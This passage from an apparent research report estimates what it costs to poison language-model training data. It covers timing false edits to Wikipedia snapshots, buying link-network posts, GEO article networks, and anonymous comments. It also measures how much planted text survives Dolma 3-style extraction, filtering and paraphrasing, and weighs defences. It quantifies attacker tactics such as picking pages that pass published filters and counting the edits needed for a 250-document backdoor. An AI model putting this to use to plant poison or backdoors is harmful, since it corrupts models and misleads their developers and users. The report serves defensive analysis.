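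The table covers only the text that developers take directly from Wikipedia. The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's volunteer-written newspaper, notes that Wikipedia articles may more often reach language models through larger collections such as Common Crawl. An attacker can't use the Foundation's timetable to target those copies, and a false edit has to last until the crawler happens to visit the page.

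### The price of one edit

Nobody could reach the rates in the last column, because Dolma 3's pool contains 6.67 million documents from Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks, and attempting to edit each one within a day would take 77 edits a second. The 6.5% is more useful as the inclusion probability, *p*, in the cost formula. At that probability, an attacker would need about 15 attempts for each poisoned article in the snapshot.

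Suppose a person earning $15 an hour needs ten minutes to write a plausible false sentence and add it to an article. Each attempt then costs $2.50, and each poisoned article in the snapshot costs about $38. Ai2 used only 64% of the Wikipedia documents in its final mix, so each poisoned article that reaches training costs about $60.

A language model can write the sentence for much less. The inclusion probability after Ai2's selection is about 4%, so at one cent per attempt a poisoned article would cost about 24 cents, compared with an estimated 25 cents for a surviving comment on a page that accepts comments. But the one-cent assumption is less believable for Wikipedia, because volunteers who notice one bad edit can find and undo all the account's other edits and block it. The attacker then needs new accounts and new addresses, so the cost per attempt *c* rises as the campaign grows.

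An attack would also take up volunteers' time. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough for one kind of backdoor. Based on the 6.5% figure, an attacker would need about 3,850 edits to get that many poisoned articles into one snapshot. At ten minutes each, the edits would take the attacker 640 hours, worth $9,600. If volunteers needed two minutes to notice and undo each edit, they would spend 128 hours, which neither the attacker nor the developer would pay for.

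Two minutes is a realistic estimate of the time a volunteer needs to undo crude vandalism. A false claim that cites an obscure book might take an attacker ten minutes to write and a volunteer an afternoon to disprove. Developers benefit from this volunteer work for free, and no other large source of web text is filtered this way. But it protects a snapshot only if volunteers remove the false edit before the snapshot is taken.

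### Falsehoods that need no timing

An edit that lasts longer than the interval between snapshots will be in at least one of them, even if the attacker doesn't time it. In 2005 the American journalist John Seigenthaler discovered that his Wikipedia biography had falsely linked him to the Kennedy assassinations for about four months. An article on the "Bicholim conflict", an invented war in Goa, stayed up from 2007 until the end of 2012, and for most of that time it carried the "good article" label that volunteers award. If snapshots were taken monthly, it would have been in more than 60 of them.

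Larger efforts have lasted even longer. On the Chinese Wikipedia, one user spent about a decade writing some 200 connected articles on medieval Russian history, much of it invented, before a novelist noticed in 2022. On the Croatian Wikipedia, a group of administrators, whose job was to revert falsehoods, promoted nationalist distortions of history for roughly as long.

These cases are famous because they lasted, so we can learn little from them about the average false edit. They do show that the reversion data miss the most durable falsehoods, and that an attacker can plant a falsehood that lasts instead of timing an edit to a snapshot. This takes a lot of work, though. The Chinese hoax took one person years, and its author doesn't seem to have had language models in mind. Governments can sustain such work more easily than a lone vandal, and The Signpost's *Single-page Edition* (2026) carried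 a report in February headed "Global powers see Wikipedia as fundamental target for manipulation".

### Two ways to spoil the timing

Carlini and colleagues suggested that the Wikimedia Foundation copy the articles in random order over 24 hours. An attacker who doesn't know when an article will be copied has to keep the false text in place until then. They put the average time to reversion at 2.5 hours, about a tenth of the day, and concluded that random order would protect 89.5% of articles.

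Assuming that every false edit lasts 2.5 hours is too optimistic. The slowest tenth of reversions take more than a day, so those edits would survive the whole copying period whatever order the articles were copied in. The published percentages for reversion times imply that between 11% and 33% of edits made at the start would still be there when their article was copied. Random order would then protect between 67% and 89% of articles, and fewer if the attacker used multiple accounts to restore edits that volunteers removed.

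Even the original figure leaves 10.5% of articles exposed. Without a defence, an attacker who edits an hour before the copy succeeds 32% of the time, and one who knows the exact minute almost never fails. These are fairer comparisons than the 6.5% success rate with no defence, which is lower than 10.5% but is a deliberately low estimate of what an attacker could achieve.

The other proposed defense is to delay the snapshot's release. The Foundation would copy each article, wait a day, apply any reversions that trusted moderators had made in the meantime, and then publish. Volunteers revert about 50% of the edits in question within five minutes and 90% within a day, so for edits made five minutes before the copy, the delay would cut the share that survives from about 50% to about 10%. The delay would help less against an attacker who edits an hour ahead, cutting the share from 32% to about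 10%.

The hold is the better of the two defences. It adds a one-day delay, and an attacker gains nothing by restoring the false text during the wait. It requires a list of trusted moderators, because an attacker could otherwise use the wait to delete true statements. Neither defence helps much when an article has little activity, when its language has few moderators, or when a change is subtle enough that a human reviewer would accept it.

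### How Wikimedia makes its snapshots in 2026

Carlini and colleagues told Wikimedia's researchers about the weakness before publishing, and the researchers acknowledged it. The Wikimedia Foundation has since rebuilt much of the process for other reasons. On 12 January 2026 it decided to publish snapshots monthly instead of twice a month, according to *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), an entry in Wikimedia Phabricator, its public task tracker. The run due on 20 January never started, and users who depended on it had to ask why. The change halves the number of snapshots an attacker can target in a year.

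The same decision made public the output of a new export system, which the Foundation's engineers built to be simple and reliable. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Airflow jobs to do monthly XML dumps* describes exports that start on the 1st of the month and read from stored tables instead of visiting the articles one by one. It also reports that a test run of English Wikipedia's full history took about 26 hours. One of the tables holds the current version of every page, and Wikimedia Phabricator's *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1* reports that the Foundation refreshes it daily.

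These plans include neither random order nor a hold. The closest thing to a review is the daily check in Wikimedia Phabricator's *[Dumps 2] Reconciliation mechanism to detect and fetch missing/mismatched revisions*, a 2024 design. The check compares the stored tables with Wikipedia's own database to find missing or damaged edits, so it would not catch a false edit that arrived intact.

It is unclear whether the new system makes frontrunning easier or harder. If it takes every article from one fixed version of a table, the day-long spread of copy times disappears and the 6.5% no longer applies. But a single cut-off on a known date isn't necessarily harder to predict than millions of separate ones, and nobody seems to have repeated the measurement. The old system still produces the file that contains only the current text of articles and related pages, which is the natural choice for training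 a language model. In early 2026 the engineers had no plan to retire the old system.

Developers could get most of the benefit of a hold without the Foundation's help by downloading two consecutive monthly snapshots and keeping only the passages that appear in both. An attacker would then have to succeed twice. If each attempt has a 6.5% chance of success and the two are independent, both succeed about 0.4% of the time. The Wikipedia text in Ai2's corpora takes up 16 gigabytes, so an ordinary computer could make the comparison. Developers would lose the newest month of edits, which hardly matters if they are content with Wikipedia text as old as Dolma 3's.

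## What does it cost to write text and spread it across the web?

Wikipedia is only a small part of most corpora. To plant text elsewhere on the web, an attacker has to write it and get it onto pages that crawlers visit. The cost per attempt, *c*, includes both steps. Language models have made writing almost free, but placement still uses up domains and accounts, which cost money.

### The price of the words

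Souly and colleagues used 250 poisoned documents averaging 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 tokens in all. A much larger campaign might need 100 million tokens, about 0.0017% of Dolma 3's training mix.

On 21 November 2026, OpenAI's *Flagship models* listed GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's strongest model, at $40 per million output tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* listed the same price for the model in its title. OpenAI's small GPT-6 Luna cost $0.25 per million at the half-price rate for slower processing. In September, DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* listed V4 Flash at $0.66 per million outside peak hours.

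Members of the Editorial Freelancers Association typically charged 25 to 45 cents a word for blog posts in 2025, according to its *2026 Rate Chart* (2026), which draws on a survey of more than 1,100 members. Mediabistro, a site for media workers, associates rates below 10 cents a word with content mills and very junior writers. Propaganda workers earn far less. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, collected reports of Russian operations that paid $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and expected 5 to 25 posts an hour. Musser estimated that a post of about 40 tokens cost 44 cents on average.

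The table converts these rates, assuming three words for every four tokens:

| Writer | Date of price | Per million tokens | 250 documents (420,000 tokens) | 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, half-price rate | November 2026 | $0.25 | $0.11 | $25 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, off-peak | September 2026 | $0.66 | $0.28 | $66 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | $40 | $16.80 | $4,000 |
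| Russian propaganda worker | 2014 to 2022 | $11,000 | $4,600 | $1.1 million |
| Content mill at 10 cents a word | 2026 | $75,000 | $31,500 | $7.5 million |
| Freelance blog writer | 2025 | $187,500 to $337,500 | $79,000 to $142,000 | $19 million to $34 million |

The model prices cover output only. Providers also charge for any reasoning a model does before it writes, which can make the bill several times larger. But even at ten times the listed price, GPT-6 Luna would write the 250 documents for about a dollar.

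Prices have recently fallen most for the cheapest models. Musser's 2023 figure for GPT-4, then OpenAI's most powerful model, works out to $60 per million tokens, only 50% more than the price of its 2026 successor. But Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported in July that OpenAI was cutting the price of its cheapest GPT-5.6 model by roughly 80%, to $1.20, and by late September OpenAI listed the next version at $0.50 before any discount.

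Musser estimated much smaller savings than the table suggests. He thought most propagandists would have a person check every post, so labour would still make up most of the cost, and a highly reliable model would save at most about 70%. If a worker can check posts four times as fast as they can write them, and accepts nine in ten, a usable post costs about 12 cents, with only a fraction of a cent going to the model. A poisoner has less reason to pay for checking, because the text mainly has to get past automatic filters. Some poison can be made without a model. Souly and colleagues built their documents from the opening of an existing text, a trigger and several hundred randomly chosen tokens.

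Cheaper models would hardly change the cost of an attack. The comments that Graf and colleagues tested were about 38 words long, and even GPT-6.2 Astra would write one for a fifth of a cent. If writing and posting a comment costs one cent, as assumed earlier, most of that is the cost of posting.

### The trade in links

Search spam provides the best evidence on the price of placing text on the web. Search engines treat a link to a site as a sign of its importance, so people who want a higher rank pay for links, and each link has to appear on a page. *Misinformation Resilient Search Rankings with Webgraph-based Interventions* (2024) describes link schemes as probably the most common tactic that search engines forbid.

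Some sellers put links on other people's sites, through comments or fake user profiles, while others own the sites they use. A private blog network is a group of sites, often built on expired domains, that exist to link to paying customers. According to *A Survey on Adversarial Information Retrieval on the Web* (2019), some search engines rank older domains higher, which makes expired names more attractive to spammers. Gizmodo described how the domain of a lapsed publication, The Morningside Post, reappeared with what looked like paid links. The head of one company linked there said it might have bought its link "as part of a batch".

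For *Purchased Fame*, Van Goethem, Miramirkhani and colleagues (2019) bought 12 link packages for $427 in total, in or before 2017. They bought each package for a different, recently expired domain that they had registered. Before buying the links, they restored each site's old content and left the site alone for at least four months so that the change of owner would not distort the results. Most sellers used private blog networks, where each link usually came with a post of several hundred words on a related subject.

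| Type of package | Packages bought | Price of each | Links delivered by each | Price per link | 250 links at that price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake profiles and social pages | 3 | $6 | 26 to 74 | $0.08 to $0.23 | $20 to $58 |
| Blog network, cheapest | 1 | $6 | 27 | $0.22 | $56 |
| Blog network, middle range | 4 | $24 to $30 | 5 | $4.80 to $6.00 | $1,200 to $1,500 |
| Blog network, expensive | 2 | $59 and $86 | 7 and 16 | $8.43 and $5.38 | $2,107 and $1,344 |
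| Mixture of methods | 1 | $72 | 281 | $0.26 | $64 |

The twelfth package cost $72 and came without a count of links. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's figures. The prices include the text and are about nine years old, so they may have fallen with the cost of writing or risen with other costs. The buyers chose only the address and a few keywords, and a seller might charge more to publish a customer's own text.

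Even so, 250 posts at $6 each cost $1,500, about 90 times the cost of generating 250 long documents with GPT-6.2 Astra. That covers only getting the posts online. Assuming one in ten reaches the corpus, the attacker would have to buy 2,500 posts, for $15,000, to get 250 into it.

The gap between 22 cents and $8.43 probably reflects a difference in reputation. In *Tranco* (2018), a study of how easily people can manipulate lists of popular sites, researchers bought links and also found that the price depended on the linking site's reputation. Someone buying links to rank higher in search pays for reputation because a link from a disreputable site may not help their ranking and can even hurt it. A poisoner needs a page that the crawler visits and the filters keep, which is a lower standard in some respects. If a cheap network meets that standard, the poisoner can buy its links at a low price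 because search engines have made them nearly worthless to other buyers.

Reputation may still matter to a poisoner because Common Crawl takes more pages from domains that rank well in the web's network of links. The *Tranco* researchers improved their position in a ranking by the company Majestic, which counted links regardless of quality, and held it for more than two months after they stopped paying. It is unclear whether anyone could buy a better rank in Common Crawl's crawl so easily.

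Other placements cost the spammer almost nothing. Companies sometimes abandon a cloud server but leave a web address pointing to it, and whoever takes over the server benefits from the company's reputation. *Cloudy with a Chance of Cyberattacks* (2024) found some form of search spam in 75% of the page samples it collected from addresses hijacked this way. Automated linking also remains common. *User First Intelligence* (2026) tracked a new section of a website that had links from 19 domains after 37 days and about 900 after 75. Nearly all the domains had cheap endings such as .info and .asia, and many of the links advertised link sellers.

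The trade is big enough to supply far more posts than a poisoner would need. Van Goethem and colleagues estimated that one provider's revenue could exceed $100,000 a month, which is equivalent to more than 16,000 posts at $6 each. But a few sellers may account for much of this capacity. *Characterizing Key Stakeholders in an Online Black-Hat Marketplace* (2015) estimated one marketplace's revenue at $1.3 million or more and found that fewer than 0.04% of its users generated 56% of that revenue. Most of these sellers' income came from search spam, so removing a few of them would have shut down much of that market.

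### Articles written for machines

A newer trade, which the industry calls generative engine optimisation (GEO), sells influence over AI assistants. When an assistant looks up web pages to answer a question, its answer depends on their content, so companies now publish articles for assistants to find. GEO works through retrieval and does not need to affect training, but it involves publishing fluent text in bulk for machines to read, which is much closer to what a poisoner needs than a list of links is.

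Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GEOHunter*, mapped one such network on three Chinese platforms. They ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a commercial vendor, noted which accounts published them, and found more accounts by searching for the names of those accounts' other clients. By October 2026, they had collected the articles of 1,985 accounts and classified 466,357 of them as paid promotion. Only the two articles they ordered are certainly paid, but a person who checked a sample of 153 agreed with the labels 89% of the time.

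On average, each account had published about 235 promotional articles, slightly fewer than the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment. If all 466,357 articles were as long as those documents, generating them with GPT-6 Luna would cost less than $400 at its September list price. The network's main expense must be creating and running nearly 2,000 accounts and finding clients.

These accounts had hardly any human readers. On Bilibili, a video platform that also hosts articles, they had a median of nine followers. Tang and colleagues put buyers' questions to nine assistants and retrieved as many of the cited pages as they could. Between 4.5% and 20% of the retrieved pages came from the network, depending on how strictly a page was attributed to it. Evidently, a text doesn't have to be popular with people before assistants cite it. How often the same articles reach a training corpus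 is unknown.

### Demoting spam and deleting it

Google has named two of these practices in its spam policies since March 2024. Expired domain abuse means buying a lapsed domain name mainly to exploit its old search reputation. Scaled content abuse means producing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings, whether people or machines write them. Google can rank such pages lower or leave them out of its results.

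Independent measurements suggest that such measures work unevenly. In Van Goethem and colleagues' test, the expensive packages produced no visible improvement on Google, and two of the sites that received them fell in its results. On Bing, however, four of the 12 sites, including one that had received a $6 package, rose from outside the top 50 to first place for a relevant query. *Reflected Search Poisoning for Illicit Promotion* (2024) counted a different kind of spam, advertisements for illicit goods and services that spammers had inserted into search results through other people's sites. Between November 2022 and November 2023, the number of these advertisements fell from 458,710 to 672 on Bing, but only from 6.9 million to 5.1 million on Google. Over the same year, the number of distinct contact details in Google's results rose by more than half, so the spammers were still active.

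Search companies don't publish what this work costs them, but *Purchased Fame* allows a rough estimate for blog networks. Van Goethem and colleagues started from the sites that had sold them links, followed the links outwards, and used a classifier to identify 3,552 network sites among 52,777 candidates. On hand-labelled sites, 98.5% of those the classifier flagged were network sites, and it found 98.4% of all the network sites. The crawl took 15 rented machines about a month. If each machine cost $50 and each of the 1,027 sites they labelled took five minutes of labour at $50 an hour, the total is about $5,500 including the $427 for links, or $1.54 per network site found. A seller pays at least $11 a year to replace a penalised .com domain, and more for one with a good reputation.

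That comparison favours the defender if the penalty destroys the domain's value, as it does for a search spammer. In 2013, Google uncovered and penalised a network of sites called Anglo Rank, which made the domains useless for promotion. But a page penalised in Google's results stays online, and a crawler that builds its own list of sites can still collect it. To stop a poisoner, the host has to delete the page or the developer has to filter it out.

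The classifier would probably also do worse against poison, because it relies heavily on outgoing links, which a poisoner may not need. Using only features of each site's pages, it had a precision of 87.7% and a recall of 73.8%, and four of the five most useful features concerned outgoing links. The results rose above 98% only when the researchers added data on which customers each site linked to. A blog network can't hide this pattern because its business is linking to customers, whereas a poisoner has no customers.

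Tang and colleagues likewise found that platforms need to look at how accounts behave as well as what their articles contain. Their rule flagged accounts that promoted several clients, copied one another's titles, or posted about the same client within a day of at least two other accounts. On a hand-labelled sample, its precision and recall were both 92.3%. These behaviours are signs of a large business, so someone with 250 articles and one message might show few of them.

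### What stops a comment

A site's owner and the makers of its software decide what visitors can post in comments. Graf and colleagues found that WordPress, a popular program for running websites, was present on 85% of pages with a comment system, so a change to its defaults could affect much of the web. In the same sample, 84,429 of 372,883 pages (23%) had a form that accepted comments without an account. The share was 21% for WordPress and about 5% for Disqus, a commenting service.

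Graf and colleagues suggest that sites require accounts, limit how often each visitor can post, and use moderation tools that flag repetitive comments, but they didn't measure how well these defenses work. For ethical reasons, they posted only to their own WordPress test sites, which allowed anonymous comments. Their survival estimates come from simulated comments and assume that no spam filter or moderator intervenes.

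An attacker on the open web would face both. Under the earlier assumptions, each comment that survived data processing cost 25 cents, so 250 would cost about $63. If spam filters blocked 90% of attempts, the cost would rise to $625, and at 99% to $6,250. The share of comments that filters block therefore affects the total far more than the price of the model that writes them.

Link sellers' prices indirectly show what such obstacles cost. The cheapest package in Van Goethem and colleagues' study cost 8 cents per link delivered, which had to cover any attempts that websites blocked. If a delivered comment also cost 8 cents and about 4% survived data processing, 250 surviving comments would cost roughly $500. This is only a guide because the links were on profile pages, not in comments, but it suggests that one cent was too low.

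Many sites have long discouraged comment spam by adding a "nofollow" tag to links in comments, so that search engines don't count them. The tag costs the site almost nothing and removes much of the reward for spamming. It does not prevent poisoning, because poison does not depend on links and the comment's text is still there for a crawler to copy.

### Paying without knowing the result

Search spam shows that placement is easy to buy, but it is a poorer guide to the full cost of a poisoning campaign, because a spammer learns from each purchase. The sellers in Van Goethem and colleagues' study delivered within two days to two weeks, usually with a list of the pages, and buyers could check their rank every day. If only one seller in five is effective, a customer can buy a $30 package from each and then spend the rest of the budget on the one that works.

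An attacker can't run that test. Common Crawl's archives are public, so an attacker can find out within weeks whether they contain a page, but not whether the page will pass a developer's filters or affect a model. For Olmo 3, an attacker would have had to wait about a year after the newest crawl to learn the effect on the model. An attacker who can't tell the five sellers apart has to divide the money among them. If only one seller's pages survive, each surviving document costs five times as much as it would have if the attacker had known which seller to choose.

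GEO companies don't have this problem, because their clients pay for recommendations from assistants and can see within days whether they are getting them. Some of the same articles may later end up in a training corpus, in which case the client's payment for retrieval will have covered the whole cost of placing them.

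## How much planted text survives until training?

An attacker can't follow a planted comment through a developer's software, but if the developer has released that software, anyone can run it on similar pages and count how many get through. Graf and colleagues did this in July 2026 with the tools behind Dolma 3, using a method they call HalfLife. It estimates the share of planted text that gets through each stage between the web page and the finished corpus, then multiplies the shares.

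For comments, the formula is

inclusion probability = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered)

P(injectable) is the share of crawled pages on which an outsider could leave a comment. P(captured) is the chance that a comment on such a page ends up in the text that the software extracts from it. P(not filtered) is the chance that the extracted page then passes the filters. The estimates give

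0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13%

The last value is the product of the pass rates of three successive filters, which let through 28.8%, 40.4% and 47.1% of the pages that reached them. An attacker who could always get past the strictest filter would still lose 81% of the pages to the other two.

Deduplication removed nothing further, but the sample came from a single crawl, where duplicates are less common. The real Dolma 3 draws on 104 crawls that often visited the same pages. Even there, deduplication may not remove many planted comments, because the recipe keeps the newest of several near-copies. According to *Olmo 3*, the pass that looks for repeated passages only marks those of 500 bytes or more, and a 38-word comment is about half that long.

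The 3.4% probably counts only pages with an open comment form, meaning one that requires no account. The sample was 100 of the 100,000 archive files in Common Crawl's December 2025 crawl. *December 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Vaughan and Nagel, 2025) reports 2.16 billion pages in that crawl, so 100 average files would hold about 2.16 million. The 372,883 pages with a comment system would be about 17% of these, and the 84,429 with an open form about 3.9%, which is much closer to 3.4%. If the 3.4% does leave out pages that require an account, an attacker willing to register accounts would have roughly four times as many pages to choose from, at a higher price per comment.

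### From a probability to a number of posts

The backdoor experiment by Souly and colleagues used 250 documents. To get that many into the training data, an attacker choosing pages at random from the crawl would have to target about 190,000 of them, which is 250 divided by the inclusion probability. If the attacker targets only pages that accept comments, P(injectable) drops out of the formula. The inclusion probability is then 0.719 × 0.055, the 4% used earlier to price comments, and the attacker needs about 6,300 successful posts.

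Both numbers describe the same campaign, since 190,000 random pages include about 6,300 usable ones. The attacker would pay only for comments on the usable pages, so multiplying the price per comment by 190,000 would overstate the bill about thirtyfold. Checking whether a page has an open comment form costs very little, and the researchers' sample alone contained 13 times as many such pages as the attacker would need.

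These figures are averages, so an attacker who stops at 6,300 posts will fall short of 250 documents about half the time. If each page survived independently of the others, about 7,000 posts would give a 95% chance of success. But pages on the same site share a layout and tend to pass or fail together, so the number that survive is harder to predict when an attacker posts on only a few sites.

Moderation, which HalfLife leaves out, would raise both numbers. Graf and colleagues detected comment forms in each page's saved code, which doesn't show whether the site filters spam, and they acknowledge that they may have overcounted the usable pages. If only one attempt in ten stayed up until the crawler came, the attacker would need 63,000 attempts to make 6,300 successful posts, and the equivalent number of random pages would rise from 190,000 to 1.9 million.

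On the researchers' own WordPress test sites, a comment that began "I am Llama" passed through the crawler and text extractor unchanged, so a comment posted on an unguarded site can reach the extracted text.

A surviving comment also contains much less poison than one of Souly and colleagues' documents. At about 50 tokens each, 250 comments contain some 12,700 tokens of poison, or 3% of the 420,000 in the original experiment. The 6,300 posts would therefore match that experiment's document count but not its token count.

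### Is that more than all of Wikipedia?

The 0.13% is a share of all pages in a crawl before any cleaning. Graf and colleagues point out that it exceeds Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, which is 0.067% by documents, but that share is measured after cleaning, so the two percentages are not directly comparable.

Counting documents avoids the problem. Of the 2.16 billion pages in the December 2025 crawl, 3.4% is about 73 million and 0.13% is about 2.9 million. Dolma 3's pool has 6.67 million documents from Wikipedia and Wikibooks, so an attacker with a comment on every suitable page in the crawl would get fewer than half as many documents into the corpus as those two sites supply. Common Crawl reports that its October 2026 crawl was the same size, so using it would give much the same result.

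By continuing to poison later crawls, the attacker could pass Wikipedia's total after four more. About 783 million of the addresses in the December crawl were new to the archive. If each later crawl brought as many new addresses, and the attacker covered those too, each would add about one million poisoned documents.

Such a campaign is unlikely, though. It would mean posting 73 million comments in a month, or 28 every second, and at one cent each they would cost about $730,000. Graf and colleagues' comparison is better read as a measure of how much of the web strangers can post on. An attacker who wants to plant 250 documents needs only about one in every 11,600 suitable pages. The researchers think an attacker could more realistically fill a large share of the available text in languages with little text online.

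### Better wording does not help

Dolma 3's filters are published, so an attacker could run them privately and rewrite a comment until it passes. Graf and colleagues tested this strategy with GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model, as the attacker. They gave it three kinds of goal: spreading a false fact, defaming a public figure, and confusing a model about which company made it. For each goal, GPT-4.1 wrote a comment, the researchers inserted it into a simulated page and ran the page through the whole pipeline, and GPT-4.1 used the result to revise the comment. Survival did not rise significantly over the rounds.

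The likely reason is that the filters score whole pages, so a single comment, whether well written or absurd, doesn't change whether the page passes. In one published example, the comment said that gravity does not exist in Australia. The page's quality score was about 0.003 on a scale from zero to one, well above the 0.00001 threshold for pages on that topic.

An attacker therefore gains little by spending more on each text, but could gain a lot by choosing better pages. Graf and colleagues expect strategic attackers to do this, particularly against open projects that publish their sources, but they did not measure the gain. At best, every chosen page would pass the filters. The inclusion probability would then be 71.9%, and 250 surviving documents would take about 350 successful posts instead of 6,300.

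### Why advertisements never arrive

Graf and colleagues found that the text of advertisements placed automatically by networks such as Google AdSense does not reach the corpus at all. Advertising would otherwise seem an easier route than comments, because an advertiser can put words on thousands of pages without dealing with their owners.

Common Crawl saves pages without running their scripts, and these advertising networks choose an advertisement only when the scripts run. The researchers found no text advertisements among more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 saved pages. Of the slots, 92.9% were empty placeholders, 6.9% were traces of advertising code that the researchers could not classify, and 0.15% were picture banners with no readable text.

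Some crawlers do run scripts, so the researchers fetched 10,000 of the pages again with a program that loads each page as a browser would. Most of the slots now filled, but 75.9% of them held an iframe, a separate document from the advertiser's side. A crawler that reads only the surrounding page's text misses what is inside it. Another 5.6% put text directly on the page, but advertisers had written none of it. About two thirds was topic suggestions that Google shows when it has no ad to place, and the rest was stray program code.

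In the cost formula, an inclusion probability near zero makes the price per poisoned document very high, even when the advertising is cheap. The result doesn't extend to paid content that a site's owner publishes as part of the page. Graf and colleagues excluded sponsored articles, affiliate links and banners that publishers place themselves. Posts that link sellers provide are also ordinary page text, so the result doesn't cover them either.

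### What paraphrasing preserves

Some developers have a language model paraphrase web pages before training, and this step can also remove poison. Graf and colleagues measured how much it removes from poisoned documents that had already passed the filters, using more than 250 documents of each of four kinds. They cut the text into passages of up to 225 words and asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to paraphrase each passage in the style of Wikipedia.

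The last column of this table is the 6,300 successful posts divided by the share preserved, assuming that all four kinds get through the earlier stages equally well and that the developer trains only on the rewritten text.

| Planted text | What had to survive | Documents tested | Share preserved | Successful posts for 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim that one company or product is better than another | The claim | 300 | 65.3% | 9,700 |
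| Harmful answer with a trigger | The trigger | 300 | 6.7% | 94,000 |
| Gibberish after a trigger | The trigger and the gibberish | 257 | 1.2% | 530,000 |
| Repetition of earlier instructions after a trigger | The repetition, word for word | 310 | 1.0% | 630,000 |

Rewriting therefore raises the cost of planting a plain claim by about half, and the cost of planting gibberish more than eightyfold. Graf and colleagues chose comparisons between companies for their own training experiments partly for this reason. Rewriting also changed the format of claims that survived. The researchers had written them as questions and answers, but only 34.3% of the documents kept that format.

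The content of the harmful answers survived in 70% of the documents, ten times as often as the trigger. The rewritten pages therefore contain many harmful answers but few examples linking them to the trigger, so the attacker would have much less control over when a model trained on these pages produced harmful answers.

Newer models may not be better at removing false claims. The researchers asked GPT-4o-mini only to paraphrase, and a more capable model would presumably reproduce a claim more faithfully. Removing false claims would require asking the model to check facts as well, which is more expensive.

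Rewriting also protects a developer only if the new text replaces the old. For Olmo 3, Ai2 mainly added generated text to the original data instead of replacing it. The short training stage after pretraining took 5.9% of its tokens from study questions generated from Reddit posts and 3% from reading exercises based on Wikipedia. The pretraining mix also included ordinary Wikipedia text, so even if rewriting an article as an exercise removed a trigger, the model could still have seen it in the original article.

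### How much depends on the recipe

HalfLife's estimates for comments all use Dolma 3's recipe, but other developers make different choices, starting with how they extract text. Resiliparse's *HTML2Text*, the documentation for the text extractor that Ai2 used, lists a setting that treats comment sections as part of a page's main content. Trafilatura's *Core functions* describes a similar option in another popular extractor, where it is on by default. A developer who turns such an option off could lower P(captured) far below 71.9%, but would also lose honest discussions along with the planted ones.

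The choice of extractor affects which pages survive even when the filters stay the same. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) extracted the same crawled pages with three tools, then applied identical filters and deduplication. Only 39% of the pages that survived with at least one tool survived with more than one. The differences also clustered by site. On about a quarter of the domains with at least 50 surviving pages, a single tool accounted for at least 60% of those pages.

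Li and colleagues recommend that developers combine the output of several extractors, which gave them up to 71% more tokens without lowering test scores. This would also help an attacker at no extra cost, because if one extractor drops a planted page, another may keep it.

The filters differ even more. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the recipes of three corpora (C4, FineWeb and DCLM-baseline) and ran the same texts through each. One set came from Poison Fountain, a service that generates plausible text and code with deliberate errors for website owners to feed to AI crawlers. Another was a sample of 1,904 ordinary pages from Common Crawl.

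The ordinary pages are the better guide to comments, since a comment shares the fate of the page it is on. The last column applies their survival rates to comments, assuming that the extractor captures 71.9% of them, as in HalfLife:

| Recipe | Poison Fountain text kept | Ordinary crawled pages kept | Successful posts for 250 surviving comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 50.8% | 15.3% | 2,300 |
| FineWeb | 13.0% | 8.7% | 4,000 |
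| DCLM-baseline | 0.1% | 0.2% | 170,000 |

The figure of 6,300 posts for Dolma 3 falls between those for FineWeb and DCLM-baseline. The DCLM figure is very rough, because 0.2% of the sample is only about four pages, but its gap from Dolma 3 is too wide to be an accident of sampling. Ai2 modelled its early filters closely on DCLM's, so the difference probably comes from the final selection. DCLM-baseline keeps roughly the best tenth of the pages that reach its quality classifier, whereas Dolma 3 sorts pages into tiers and drops only the weaker ones. A strict cut-off could raise an attacker's costs more than twentyfold without looking for poison, but it also discards a great deal of legitimate text.

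None of the three recipes removed Poison Fountain's text because of its errors. Most of the text they removed failed a rule that requires most words on a page to contain a letter, and real technical documentation failed it even more often. Much more of the service's code survived than of its text. Zhang and colleagues found that the recipe for StarCoder2, a model trained on source code, kept 93.6% of the service's code and 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. However, Poison Fountain does not upload anything to GitHub, so someone would first have to put the code there.

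### Pages that did get in

HalfLife assumes that the crawler visits the page, and Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence on that step. They found eight public addresses that people on Reddit had described as serving generated text to crawlers, and searched Common Crawl's archives for that text. The six crawls from January to June 2026 contained 704 pages of it, 564 of them distinct, from three of the addresses. The archives had no generated text from the other five, for various mundane reasons. For example, one site blocked AI crawlers, and another assembled its text in the browser, so the archive saved the page without its content.

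*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the disinformation research group DFRLab, found that Common Crawl had also captured deliberate propaganda, in pages from the pro-Kremlin Pravda network.

Zhang and colleagues also searched the released version of FineWeb, because archived pages don't always reach a training corpus. That release stops at June 2025, and only one of the three captured sites had been crawled by then. The site runs Nepenthes, a program that traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages, mainly to waste their time. The researchers scanned the FineWeb documents from two crawls, more than 443 million in all. Common Crawl had saved 36 of the maze's pages in those crawls, and one of them was in FineWeb. That page included the phrase "the Red Sox against the Dutch", and FineWeb's language filter had rated it as English with 98.5% confidence.

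One page in 36 is 2.8%, close to the 3.0% that survived when Zhang and colleagues ran archived maze pages through their own copy of the recipe. This is some evidence that a rebuilt pipeline behaves like the real one. But one success in 36 is weak evidence of the true rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to nearly 15%. The 36 were also whole pages of nonsense on the operator's own site, where the filters had no other text to evaluate. Nobody has yet published a comparable count for comments on other people's sites, the case that HalfLife simulates.

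## How much poisoned text does an attacker need?

The campaigns priced so far aimed for 250 poisoned documents. That number comes from an experiment on one simple backdoor, and some other attack goals require hundreds of times as much text. The price also depends on whether an attacker needs a fixed number of documents or a fixed share of the corpus, because only a fixed share gets more expensive as the developer adds clean text.

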